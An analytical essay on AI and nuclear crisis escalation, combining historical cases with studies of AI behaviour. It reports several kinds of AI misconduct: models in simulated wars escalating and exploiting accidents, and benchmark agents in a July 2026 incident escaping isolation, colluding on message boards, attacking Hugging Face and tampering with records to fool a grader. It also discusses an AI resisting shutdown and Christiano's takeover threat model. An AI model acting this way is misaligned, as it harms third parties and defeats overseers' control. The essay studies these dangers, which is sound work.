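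A biased error can still be an accident. The Soviets used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it mostly data that confirmed their fears. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the resulting bias contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. The program would have overestimated the danger whether or not anybody stood to gain from a war. Errors would not be accidents in this sense if developers rewarded a system for finding targets and it reported a larger number of doubtful ones whenever the reward went up.

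A system that follows an order too literally is harder to classify. Suppose a government orders a system to keep a strait open, and the system sinks a foreign coastguard ship that has been stopping merchant vessels for inspection. The system showed initiative if it attacked because it expected this to keep the strait open, and would have left the ship alone if it had expected the opposite. The sinking would then not be an accident, even though nobody in the government wanted it, because the system chose it as a means to the government's aim. If the order had instead been to fire on any vessel that stops another, the same sinking would have been an automatic response.

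Self-protection can be an automatic response or initiative. Operators might try to switch off an air-defence system during a truce and find it still running. This would be an automatic response if engineers had added a routine that restarts the program whenever it stops, so that it could survive battle damage. It would be initiative if the system blocked the command because it could not finish its task once it was off. In principle, the operators could find out which it was by arranging for a replacement to take over the task and making sure the system had this information. The restart routine would work as before, but a system whose only goal was to get the task done might let them switch it off. A system that also had the goal of surviving would still resist.

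A state may also run many copies of the same system, some of which escalate while others in the same situation do not. Such inconsistent behaviour can still serve an aim, just as a thief may steal on some days and not on others. Judging whether the escalation is random or directed therefore requires comparing how often copies escalate when they have more or less to gain. Suppose that 3 copies in 100 open fire when they have nothing to gain, and 12 in 100 when firing would advance their aims. The increase would suggest initiative, even if nobody could have predicted which copies would fire. If the number rose only from 3 to 6, chance could easily explain it, and the state would need many more trials.

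Systems that each pursue an aim can together produce a result that serves none of those aims. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The programs traded for profit, and each sale may have made sense by itself, but the crash would count as an accident unless someone intended it.

### Comparing the three sources

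The source of a danger affects what a government can expect from it in a crisis. A long quiet period, for example, reassures a government more about accidents than about an actor that may be waiting for a better moment.

| | Accident | Automatic response | Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it happen? | At any time, but more often when forces are on alert | When its trigger occurs | When acting best serves the actor's aim |
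| Who is harmed? | Anyone who happens to be in the way | The targets its designers chose, and anyone hit by retaliation | Anyone whose harm serves the aim, possibly the actor's own principal |
| Does a quiet record show safety? | Yes, increasingly as the record grows, if conditions stay similar | Only for conditions that have already occurred | Not by itself |
| Can a threat prevent it? | No, though a threat may make people more careful | No, though a threat may influence the people who control it | Possibly, if the actor has something to lose and believes the threat |
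| What ends it? | Standing forces down and repairing faults | Removing the trigger or disabling the mechanism | Achieving the aim, losing the means to pursue it, or finding that it no longer pays |

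## Commanders, allies and provocateurs with aims of their own

Governments had to deal with people acting on their own initiative long before AI. Officers have started fights that their governments had forbidden, and armed groups have pushed two states toward war because they benefited from the hostility. Schelling thought such people could also be useful, since a state could make a threat more believable by handing the decision to someone with different motives.

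### Delegation to an agent of known motives

Schelling observed that extortionists make their threats credible by hiring thugs and sadists as collectors, and that a government can do the same by conspicuously giving authority to a military commander "of known motivation". He interpreted some alliance policy in the same way. Supporters of giving nuclear weapons to European governments argued that Moscow might sometimes doubt European resolve less than American resolve.

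Schelling illustrated the idea with a small game. The numbers below are his, but the names of the choices are added here. The rival moves first, and the state then responds. The agent receives a reward in each case but at first has no say.

| | Rival backs down | Rival presses on |
|---|---|---|
| State stands firm | State 5, rival 3, agent 2 | State 0, rival 2, agent 1 |
| State gives way | State 0, rival 4, agent 1 | State 1, rival 5, agent 0 |

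If the state makes its own decision, it will give way to a rival that presses on, because giving way earns it 1 and standing firm earns it 0. The rival foresees this, so it presses on and gets 5. If the state instead irreversibly hands its decision to the agent, who always earns more by standing firm, the rival can expect 3 from backing down and only 2 from pressing on, so it backs down. The state then gets 5, or 3 if it has to pay the agent's reward itself.

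The agent in this game cannot influence what the rival does, but a real commander often can. Suppose, as an invented variation, that the agent wants a fight and gets 3 instead of 1 by standing firm against a rival that presses on. He still stands firm, so the threat works as well as before. But he now gets more from a clash (3) than from a settlement (2), so he has a reason to provoke the rival. If the state loses 100 in a clash and the agent brings one about with probability x, delegation is worth 5(1 − x) − 100x to the state. This is better than the 1 that the state could get by itself only if x is below 3.8 percent.

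A commander who wants a fight makes the threat convincing but weakens the assurance that has to accompany it, because the rival can't be sure that backing down will satisfy him. Schelling saw an advantage in agents who cannot understand threats, and suggested that foreign-language troops may have succeeded against local uprisings partly because the rebels could not intimidate them. But he warned that someone who doesn't know his threat has failed to get through may have to carry it out, which hurts both sides.

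### Mukden, 1931

Schelling describes a state that chooses its agent deliberately, but many states have learned their agents' motives too late. Anderson, in *Push and Pull on the Periphery*, found that people on the edges of a state or empire began nearly 25 percent of important great-power expansions without authorization from the capital. This figure covers only expansions that happened, so it does not measure how often such people tried and failed.

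One case in Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* is the Japanese conquest of Manchuria in northeastern China. Japan's Kwantung Army, a force of about 10,400, guarded a leased territory and a railway there. One of its staff officers, Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, expected a world-changing war with the West and thought Japan needed Manchuria's resources to fight it. The cabinet in Tokyo preferred negotiation and feared that the Soviet Union would intervene. The cabinet had little control over the army, because the constitution placed the armed forces under the emperor, and the Kwantung Army itself supplied most of the news from Manchuria.

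Ishiwara and a fellow officer, Itagaki Seishiro, began planning an invasion in July 1929. They designed a series of operations that would trigger one another, so that the advance would be hard to stop once it began. Rumors reached Tokyo in August 1931, and on 15 September the War Ministry sent a general to prevent any plot. An accomplice at army headquarters warned the conspirators, who brought the invasion forward from 27 to 18 September. When the general arrived, Itagaki had him taken to a restaurant, where he drank until he passed out.

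At 10:20 that night, an explosion damaged the railway near the city of Mukden. A Japanese lieutenant had planted the charge so that his army could blame Chinese troops. The army then attacked a barracks that housed as many as 10,000 Chinese soldiers, whose leader, Zhang Xueliang, had ordered them not to use force against the Japanese. The cabinet met at eight the next morning and agreed to contain the fighting, but the war minister did not pass on the order until six in the evening. By then the army had taken Mukden and Changchun, a city at the northern end of the railway.

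The conquest served the officers' aim. Chinese forces in Manchuria did not resist, the Soviet Union stayed out, and the other great powers reacted mildly. The government in Tokyo fell, a more expansionist one replaced it, and on 1 March 1932 Japan established a puppet state called Manchukuo.

The officers had changed their own government's incentives. Withdrawal would have caused severe political damage in Japan, and a greater loss from conceding raises a state's critical risk. The danger the cabinet feared also turned out to be small. Anderson thinks the international risk usually decides whether a government keeps what its agents have taken. In his contrasting case, the Italian government refused to accept the port of Fiume from the people who had seized it in 1919.

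### The U-2 over Cuba, 1962

On 27 October 1962, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 with a missile, killing its pilot. Pauly and McDermott note that Moscow had not given permission. Soviet generals on the island ordered the shot while they could not reach their commander. They expected an American attack and knew the aircraft had been photographing their positions.

The shot seems to have been an act of initiative, because Soviet crews had let earlier U-2 flights pass and fired only when an attack seemed close. The generals were loyal and, like Khrushchev, wanted to protect Soviet troops, but that day he was looking for a settlement, which the shot endangered. An agent can share his principal's basic goals and still wreck his policy. The shot came closest to serving the aims of Fidel Castro, who had ordered Cuban gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft.

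Kennedy's advisers had earlier favored bombing the missile site responsible if the Soviets shot down a U-2, but he held back when one was shot down. That evening his brother Robert met the Soviet ambassador, offered a promise not to invade Cuba, and privately assured him that American missiles would leave Turkey. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles. He also wrote to Castro as if Cubans had shot down the U-2.

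This unauthorized act may have helped end the crisis by frightening both leaders, as Schelling's theory would predict. But it also tested Kennedy's restraint, and a second shot the next morning would have been much harder for him to overlook.

### Pulwama, 2019

On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber drove a car full of explosives into an Indian convoy at Pulwama in Kashmir and killed 40 paramilitary police. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a Pakistan-based group that fights Indian rule in Kashmir, claimed the attack. India held Pakistan responsible, and Pakistan denied any part in it.

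On 26 February, Indian aircraft bombed what India described as one of the group's training camps inside Pakistan. Pakistan retaliated the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. That same morning, Indian air defenses mistakenly shot down one of India's own helicopters. Indian forces were on alert because of a deliberate attack, so that attack had also increased the risk of accidents.

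Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and the crisis subsided. With a single bomber, the group had caused two nuclear powers to bomb each other's territory, although it gained nothing in Kashmir. Neither government had chosen when the confrontation would begin, but they could still end it because no other attack of that size occurred while they tried to calm things down.

### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a war between two states that a third party deliberately causes. The Nautilus Institute's *Non-state terrorism and inadvertent nuclear war* traces the name to chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up. In the 1950s, American strategists worried that a small nuclear power, by which they mostly meant China, might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

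Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, takes the classic version of catalytic nuclear war from a 1962 article by Donald Kobe. In this version, a third party attacks a nuclear power, the victim blames another state, and the two states retaliate against each other. Johnson's broader definition includes faked attacks, such as a false alert that makes a leader think he must strike first. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, adds that the third party may want only a crisis, for example to bring a nuclear-armed patron into its dispute.

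Many scholars have considered the idea unworkable. If a small state's plot came to light, the victims would probably destroy that state, and no likely gain would justify the risk. Better warning systems and communication between Washington and Moscow also made such a plot less likely to succeed.

A rough calculation shows when this objection holds. Let r be the chance that a provocation causes a war, G the third party's gain from that war, d the chance that the victims identify the culprit, and L what it then loses. The third party can expect to gain from the plot only if rG is greater than dL. Suppose, with invented figures, that r is 5 percent and d is 50 percent. G must then be more than ten times L, which is hard to imagine for a state that faces annihilation. If a crisis raises r to 25 percent, G need only be more than twice L. A group that has no territory and is willing to die may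 have so little to lose that it can expect to gain in either case, which is why Johnson concentrates on groups outside governments.

The objection also assumes that the third party must stay hidden. Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed the Pulwama attack, and India bombed Pakistan anyway because it thought Pakistan was responsible for the group. A provocateur may therefore not need to hide its role, as long as the victim holds a rival state responsible.

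Johnson thinks AI gives such groups cheaper tools. His four fictional scenarios involve a cyberattack that appears to come from another state, a cyberattack on early-warning systems, a drone swarm directed at surveillance systems, and deepfake disinformation. He also describes a real episode from 2016, when a fake news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and Israel's defense ministry dismissed the story as fiction. The episode shows how easily someone can provoke a minister, but it is weak evidence that a fake story could start a war. People choose the aim in all these cases, whereas Panda considers an AI system that acts as the third party itself.

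### How extremists sabotage a settlement

A provocateur can also act when two sides are trying to make peace. Kydd and Walter's *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why extremists can wreck some negotiations and not others. Moderates on each side want an agreement but do not fully trust each other. When extremists from one side attack, the other side has to decide whether the opposing moderates were unable or unwilling to prevent it. Kydd and Walter found that violence is most likely to wreck the talks when the targeted side believes those moderates are strong, because it then suspects that they allowed the attack.

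I illustrate the inference with invented numbers, which are not from their model. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its negotiating partner is sincere. An insincere partner makes no effort to stop extremists, who then manage an attack 80 percent of the time. A sincere partner tries to stop them, but they still succeed 20 percent of the time if the partner is strong and 70 percent if it is weak. The table shows how likely the government thinks it is, after an attack and after a quiet period, that its partner is sincere.

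| Government's view of its partner | Belief after an attack | Belief after a quiet period |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 37% | 90% |
| Weak | 67% | 78% |

An extremist attack barely affects a government's trust in a weak partner, because the government expected some attacks to get through, but it ruins trust in a strong one. A quiet period also does more for a strong partner's reputation, though, so strength helps the peace process as long as the extremists fail.

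Kydd and Walter applied their argument to Hamas, the Palestinian group that opposed the peace talks between Israel and Yasser Arafat's Palestine Liberation Organization. Hamas set off four bombs in the weeks after the first accord of September 1993, killing three Israelis, but the talks continued. In 1994, only 35 percent of Israelis thought Arafat's organization could control terrorism even after it took over Gaza and Jericho. In January 1996, Arafat won 88 percent of the vote in the first Palestinian election and looked far stronger. Hamas began a new bombing campaign the next month, Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply, and in May the Labor government lost to Benjamin Netanyahu.

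This fits the model, but the 1996 bombings were also much deadlier, which might explain their effect without any change in how Israelis saw Arafat. Another explanation for the bombings is that Hamas wanted revenge for Israel's assassination of a bomb-maker. Kydd and Walter doubt this because Palestinian actors did not generally respond in kind to Israeli actions in data for 1991 to 1995, but those data end before the 1996 attacks.

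In 1998, Hamas launched ten attacks between July and October, but Netanyahu still signed an agreement with Arafat. The agreement required the Palestinians to meet security conditions before Israel withdrew from territory, and the US Central Intelligence Agency monitored their compliance. Israelis therefore had less need to guess whether Arafat was sincere, and they learned less about him from an attack.

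Kydd and Walter, in *The Strategies of Terrorism*, later called this strategy spoiling and described its purpose as convincing the enemy that the moderates are weak and untrustworthy. A partner can be weak without being untrustworthy, since it may have been too weak to stop an attack that would otherwise make it look dishonest. But its weakness can still end negotiations, because a partner that cannot control its own side may be unable to carry out a settlement.

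The same reasoning applies to a stand-down after a nuclear crisis. If one side's forces open fire during the withdrawal, the other side has to decide whether their government ordered it. A government that has boasted of its tight control over its forces will have trouble persuading anyone that it didn't order the attack. Leaders also tend to overestimate the other side's unity, which makes a provocateur's work easier.

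### How an AI system would differ from a human agent

Governments can dismiss, imprison or execute a disobedient officer, but they do not always do so. Japan made Itagaki war minister in 1938, and he was hanged only after an Allied tribunal convicted him. In 1962 the Soviet defense minister merely reproached the generals in Cuba for acting too hastily. A government could delete or retrain an AI system, but the threat would deter the system only if its aims gave it a reason to avoid this. The government might also be unable to carry out the threat. Panda points out that AI agents that earned money to pay for their own computing would be far harder to shut down than agents confined to a developer's known computers.

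Human agents usually share some of the danger they create. The Soviet generals in Cuba would have been among the first to die in an American attack. Schelling discussed the old practice of exchanging hostages and suggested that the wives and children of American soldiers in Europe may have made the American commitment more convincing than the soldiers themselves did. An AI system has no family in a target city, and copies of it elsewhere might survive a war. But it needs electricity and computers, so a system with long-term aims could lose a great deal, while one whose only aim was to complete a task in the next hour might lose nothing.

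A government can overrule an act only if it learns about it in time. The Mukden conspirators planned for two years, and rumors of the plot reached Tokyo weeks before the explosion. Even so, nearly twenty hours passed between the explosion and the order to stop. An AI system with access to weapons might need only seconds to act, and it would not need accomplices who might talk.

An army also relies on its officers being different people. If two officers must both approve a launch, and each would wrongly approve it 10 percent of the time, independent judgment means both will be wrong only 1 percent of the time. Two copies of one AI system that always reach the same judgment will both be wrong 10 percent of the time, so the second copy adds no protection. Copies that share an aim could also pursue it in many places at once, whereas Ishiwara had to persuade each of his collaborators.

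Schelling's tactic of delegation requires an agent whose motives the rival knows. A foreign government can study a general's career and speeches, and can assume that he fears death and cares about his country. It has much less evidence about the motives of an AI system, whose own developers may not know what aims its training has produced. Developers can test copies of the system in thousands of simulated crises, which no army can do with a general, but the tests are informative only if the system would behave the same way in a real crisis. The rival would need a copy to run the tests itself, and a state is unlikely to give its enemy the system that controls its weapons.

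## Whether the failures of AI systems are random or directed

Developers can test an AI system many times in the same situation to see how often it fails and whether it fails in the same way. If it fails differently each time, it adds to the danger of a crisis much as a faulty radar does. If it keeps failing in the same direction, or fails mostly when failing would be advantageous, it may be pursuing a goal.

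Most of the recent evidence comes from large language models, programs that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and are trained on vast amounts of text. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act over many steps, for example by writing and running software.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They divided a model's error into bias, which repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes between attempts:

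error = bias² + variance

They call the share of a model's total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always goes wrong in the same way, and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose an air-defense system should hold its fire, and each run scores 1 if it does and 0 if it shoots. One system shoots every time, so its error is 1, all of it bias. Another shoots in 10 runs out of 100, so its average score is 0.9. That is 0.1 below the correct score, which makes its squared bias 0.01. Its variance is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Its total error is therefore 0.10, and 90 percent of that is variance.

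Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and generally gave it the same task at least 30 times, so its attempts differed only by chance, for example in the random choices a model makes while composing an answer. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of several sizes, with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems that took a series of actions to solve, and questions about AI risk that test a model's attitudes. For the programming problems, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed and calculated bias and variance much as in the air-defense example. For multiple-choice questions, bias measured how far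 the model's average answer was from the correct one, and variance measured how far individual answers were from that average.

The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more their errors varied. Long reasoning might be a sign of a hard question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were considerably less consistent than shorter ones, although about as accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to a question about its own disconnection.

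Model size had a less regular effect. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, variance's share of the error stayed constant or grew, though this trend was noisy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

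Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, a state that gave such systems military tasks would mainly add undirected risk. A model like Schram's, with a constant chance of catastrophe per month, could still describe that risk, although the chance would be higher when the systems had long and complicated tasks.

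However, their measure shows whether a system's failures repeat, not whether they serve an aim. In the example, the air-defense system might have shot in 10 runs because of random misreadings, or because shooting helped it in those runs. Its error-incoherence would be 90 percent either way. For a single outcome that is either right or wrong, error-incoherence equals the success rate. A system that is right with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p) and a total error of 1 − p, and dividing the first by the second gives p. A system that rarely misbehaves therefore looks incoherent even if every instance is deliberate.

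The study is also limited because bias is a distance from a target, so it can be measured only on tasks with a correct answer. For open-ended questions about AI risk, the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied. The study is therefore less informative about open-ended work, where a system would have more room to pursue its own aims.

They also point out that bias can come from two places. A model may depart from the goal that its training rewarded, or the training may have rewarded something other than what the developers wanted. They think the second problem hardly arose in their tasks, but they worry that where it does arise, it will come to dominate as models become more capable. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

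### Simulated nuclear crises

A simulated crisis gives an AI system more opportunity to choose its own course. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

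On each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intended action and, without seeing the other's choice, chose a real one, which could be different. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities, and each had a hidden value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out attack. A player won by gaining a large enough lead in territory or, if neither did, by being ahead when time ran out.

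The table shows how far each model escalated, as a share of its games.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic attack or higher | All-out nuclear attack | All-out attacks it chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | One |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | None |

The first column may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because it includes two actions that rank above tactical use but are only threats. The percentages also include actions that the simulation escalated by accident.

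Two figures in the study are easy to confuse because each describes more than one result. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, and that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent. He also reports that 86 percent of games had at least one accident, that 86 percent ended in an outright win, and that Claude's rate of tactical use was 86 percent.

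No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

#### Accidents in the simulation

The simulation included risk that was almost purely undirected. Whenever a player chose an action at the nuclear level, which began with announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program might replace it with an action one to three steps higher. The probability was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on whether the player had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high, regardless of who would gain from the change. Players could avoid these accidents by staying below the nuclear level, so the danger rose as the confrontation escalated, as it does in Schelling's theory.

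Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks were accidents, but it had already escalated far enough for an accident to cause one. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out attack, and in the other a series of tactical strikes, three steps below.

Only the player whose action changed learned that the change was an accident. The program prompted that player to consider telling its opponent, but no player ever said that an escalation had been unintended. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate. After one accidental escalation by Claude, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude had a consistent bias toward escalation and that its signals were unreliable.

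Payne interprets this as the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. But the opponents had some reason to suspect intent. His figures imply that players went at least 50 points beyond their announced action about 105 times. Even if all 46 accidents were among those cases, 59 of them, or 56 percent, would have been deliberate. An opponent that assumed intent in these cases would therefore have been right more often than not.

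The accidents were random, but some players then tried to benefit from their own. Playing against itself, Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and planned to use this "madman" reputation to secure its gains. Claude thought that an accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

#### Escalation in a role

Much of the chosen escalation seems to have been initiative, in the sense defined earlier, because it changed with the models' prospects. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. On the last turn of one of those wins, it reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat. A government that had tested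 GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have thought it far more restrained than it was with them.

The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadlines alone may not explain the change. In one, the players read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that the other faced annihilation. In another, they read that defeat would mean prison or execution for the leadership and that all options must be considered. Statements like these are likely to make a model escalate.

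The scoring also rewarded escalation. The player who took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so conceding usually led to defeat. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' forces, but a player could still win after launching them, and only a simultaneous all-out attack ended the game in mutual destruction. The scoring made the loss from disaster far smaller than it would be in a real nuclear war, and a smaller loss raises a player's critical risk.

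Payne replies to the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He says the same instructions produced very different behavior, and each model kept its own style whichever state it led. Claude, for example, often threatened the rival's major cities but never went further, while Gemini was erratic. This is good evidence that these differences came from the models. It does not show whether their shared refusal to concede came from the models or from the instructions and scoring.

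Some of the models' apparent personality also came from the roles they played. The instructions described the leader of one state as unpredictable and dramatic. Payne cites Gemini's remarks about the value of unpredictability as a sign of its strategy, but when Claude played this leader, it also wrote of using his reputation for unpredictability.

No people played the game, so we can't tell whether human players would have been more restrained under the same rules. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He also says 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with confidence.

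The instructions told the models to play leaders and to press for advantage or resist a rival. The simulation is therefore evidence of how far a model may go to achieve an aim it is given, but it is not evidence that any of the models wanted a war or had aims of its own.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

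These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and records of their reasoning. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

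#### What the agents were after

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible to complete in the required way. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They soon found a shortcut to the answers, but believed that an automated grader would read their records and reject any improperly obtained answer. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal solutions.

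OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had found their answers, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. They spent days on an elaborate and harmful project because they mistakenly feared a grader that would check. Their mistake was an accident in the sense used earlier, but they chose to carry out the project.

At least 20 percent of the agents whose records METR studied also showed interest in tampering with those records to conceal what they had done, and about 7 percent succeeded on a small scale. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated grader, not a person.

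#### Whether this was initiative

Several agents changed course when their chances of success changed. About 20 percent of the agents on the message board took part in the attack at first, and over 90 percent did after one agent showed that it could succeed. A leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might give access to the software that the agents had to exploit. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection between the two, though its record ends soon afterward and it may have run out of time.

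Another agent had prepared a way to send the others information about the grader after its own work ended. Shortly before finishing, it decided that the information wasn't worth the risk to its own score and abandoned the plan. An automatic response would have gone ahead regardless.

The behavior also kept recurring. On July 4, agents caused an outage in a system they had been using to exchange messages. OpenAI replaced the system on July 6, which erased the messages, and allowed tests to restart the next day. By July 9, agents had set up a new message board, and then another without knowing about the first. OpenAI also told the investigators that agents had been doing this in training since May. METR, citing a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, adds that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

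The case for initiative is weaker for the agents that followed others. One coordinator assigned work to hundreds of agents, and one OpenAI researcher noted that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases. Some may have treated a message from another agent as an instruction. Carrying out whatever assignment one receives is closer to an automatic response than to initiative, even when the assignment is part of someone else's plan.

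But METR also found that agents recognized the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. A desire for a high individual score cannot explain this unless those agents thought their own attempts had already failed, as some did. Agents who recruited volunteers sometimes argued that a volunteer had no score left to lose.

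In Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader of the essay suggested, as a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the grader. The two views are compatible, because trying hard to complete a task can produce initiative. Here it led to an attack on a company unrelated to the test.

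The agents' aims also differed from OpenAI's, so they were misaligned by this report's definition. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could exploit a particular flaw, while the agents wanted a passing result even when this was impossible. But they may have had no aims beyond the test, and the investigation did not examine whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances or how training had produced their behavior.

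The evidence has other limits. The records were so long that METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. The investigators found no sign that the copies lied, but were not confident that they would have noticed. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

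### Erratic steps toward a consistent aim

The attack was directed but disorderly. Some agents crashed their own machines during experiments, and one impersonated another by mistake. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. An investigator who looked only at individual steps might reasonably have called the agents a hot mess. Yet most of the messages between July 9 and the start of the attack concerned the same goal, deceiving the grader.

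Whether a failure counts as bias or variance therefore depends on what we measure and which agents we include. METR identified 533 agents who had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active during it. More than 90 percent of them joined in. If staying out is the right outcome, their success rate was below 10 percent. By the rule that error-incoherence equals the success rate, their failure was more than 90 percent bias. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and the roughly 700 attackers were at most a few percent of them. Across all the agents, the success rate was above 90 percent, so the same failure was more than 90 percent variance.

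These comparisons are rough, because the agents had different tasks and influenced one another, whereas Hägele and colleagues repeated the same task independently. Still, they show how a developer could mistake a directed failure for a random one. Most agents never attacked anyone, perhaps because they had a task they could complete or never found the message board. But nearly all the agents who had found the others and saw that an attack might help took part in one.

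A state that relied on such systems would also need to know whether adding more copies makes them safer. Hägele and colleagues found that when they averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. In the air-defense example, averaging the answers of nine copies would reduce the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02. If the same total error had instead been 0.09 bias and 0.01 variance, nine copies would reduce it only to about 0.091.

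Averaging also works only if the copies answer before anyone acts. The researchers note that this is impractical for a series of real-world actions, which usually cannot be undone. In the July attack, the copies acted as they went and shared what they learned. METR believes that together they achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

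## A system that exploits the crisis

Most agents on the message board joined the July attack on Hugging Face only after one of them had shown that it could work. For a system that is more likely to act when its chances of success are better, a confrontation between nuclear powers may be one of the best opportunities.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives an early version of this argument. He imagined that training might produce AI systems that tend to expand their own influence. While people could still recover from a revolt, such systems would gain most by being useful and looking harmless. Their incentives would change once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover. Christiano expected this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because people might then be unable to repair damage they could ordinarily repair.

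Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems. The catastrophe he describes also includes plain malfunctions, since some systems would fail when a shock put them in conditions unlike their training, and frightened people would make things worse. His argument about timing applies even without a fully automated society, as long as a crisis improves a system's chances.

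### Why a crisis helps

Leaders in a crisis have little time, little sleep and much ambiguous information. Johnson expects AI tools to appeal to them because the tools ease these pressures. He notes that people often defer to algorithms, either because they see them as hard science or because they fear a machine will outsmart them. A minister who would normally question a system's advice may accept it during a crisis. Johnson admits that his arguments are mostly deductive, because there is little evidence about nuclear escalation.

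A crisis also encourages leaders to hand over authority. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, governments may fear that AI will make conventional war so fast that they could lose before making a considered decision about nuclear weapons. They might then authorize subordinates in advance to launch, or adopt launch on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before any missile lands). Under launch on warning, a convincing false report might be enough to start a war. But the article also gives reasons to doubt that governments would take these steps, since leaders usually avoid limiting their own options, and a state that is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to take such risks. A misaligned system would therefore probably have its best opportunity in a state whose nuclear forces are easy to destroy.

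AI-enabled conflict may lack some of the checks that kept earlier crises under control. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) attributes the management of Cold War crises to communication channels built over decades, decision times of hours rather than seconds, and a shared understanding of which acts might bring a nuclear response. Great powers also had only loose control over the local forces they supported, which helped keep local fights from spreading. AI-generated disinformation could make it harder for governments to communicate. But AI could also improve early warning and crisis management, and the paper rates an overall increase in the danger of great-power war as only "somewhat likely".

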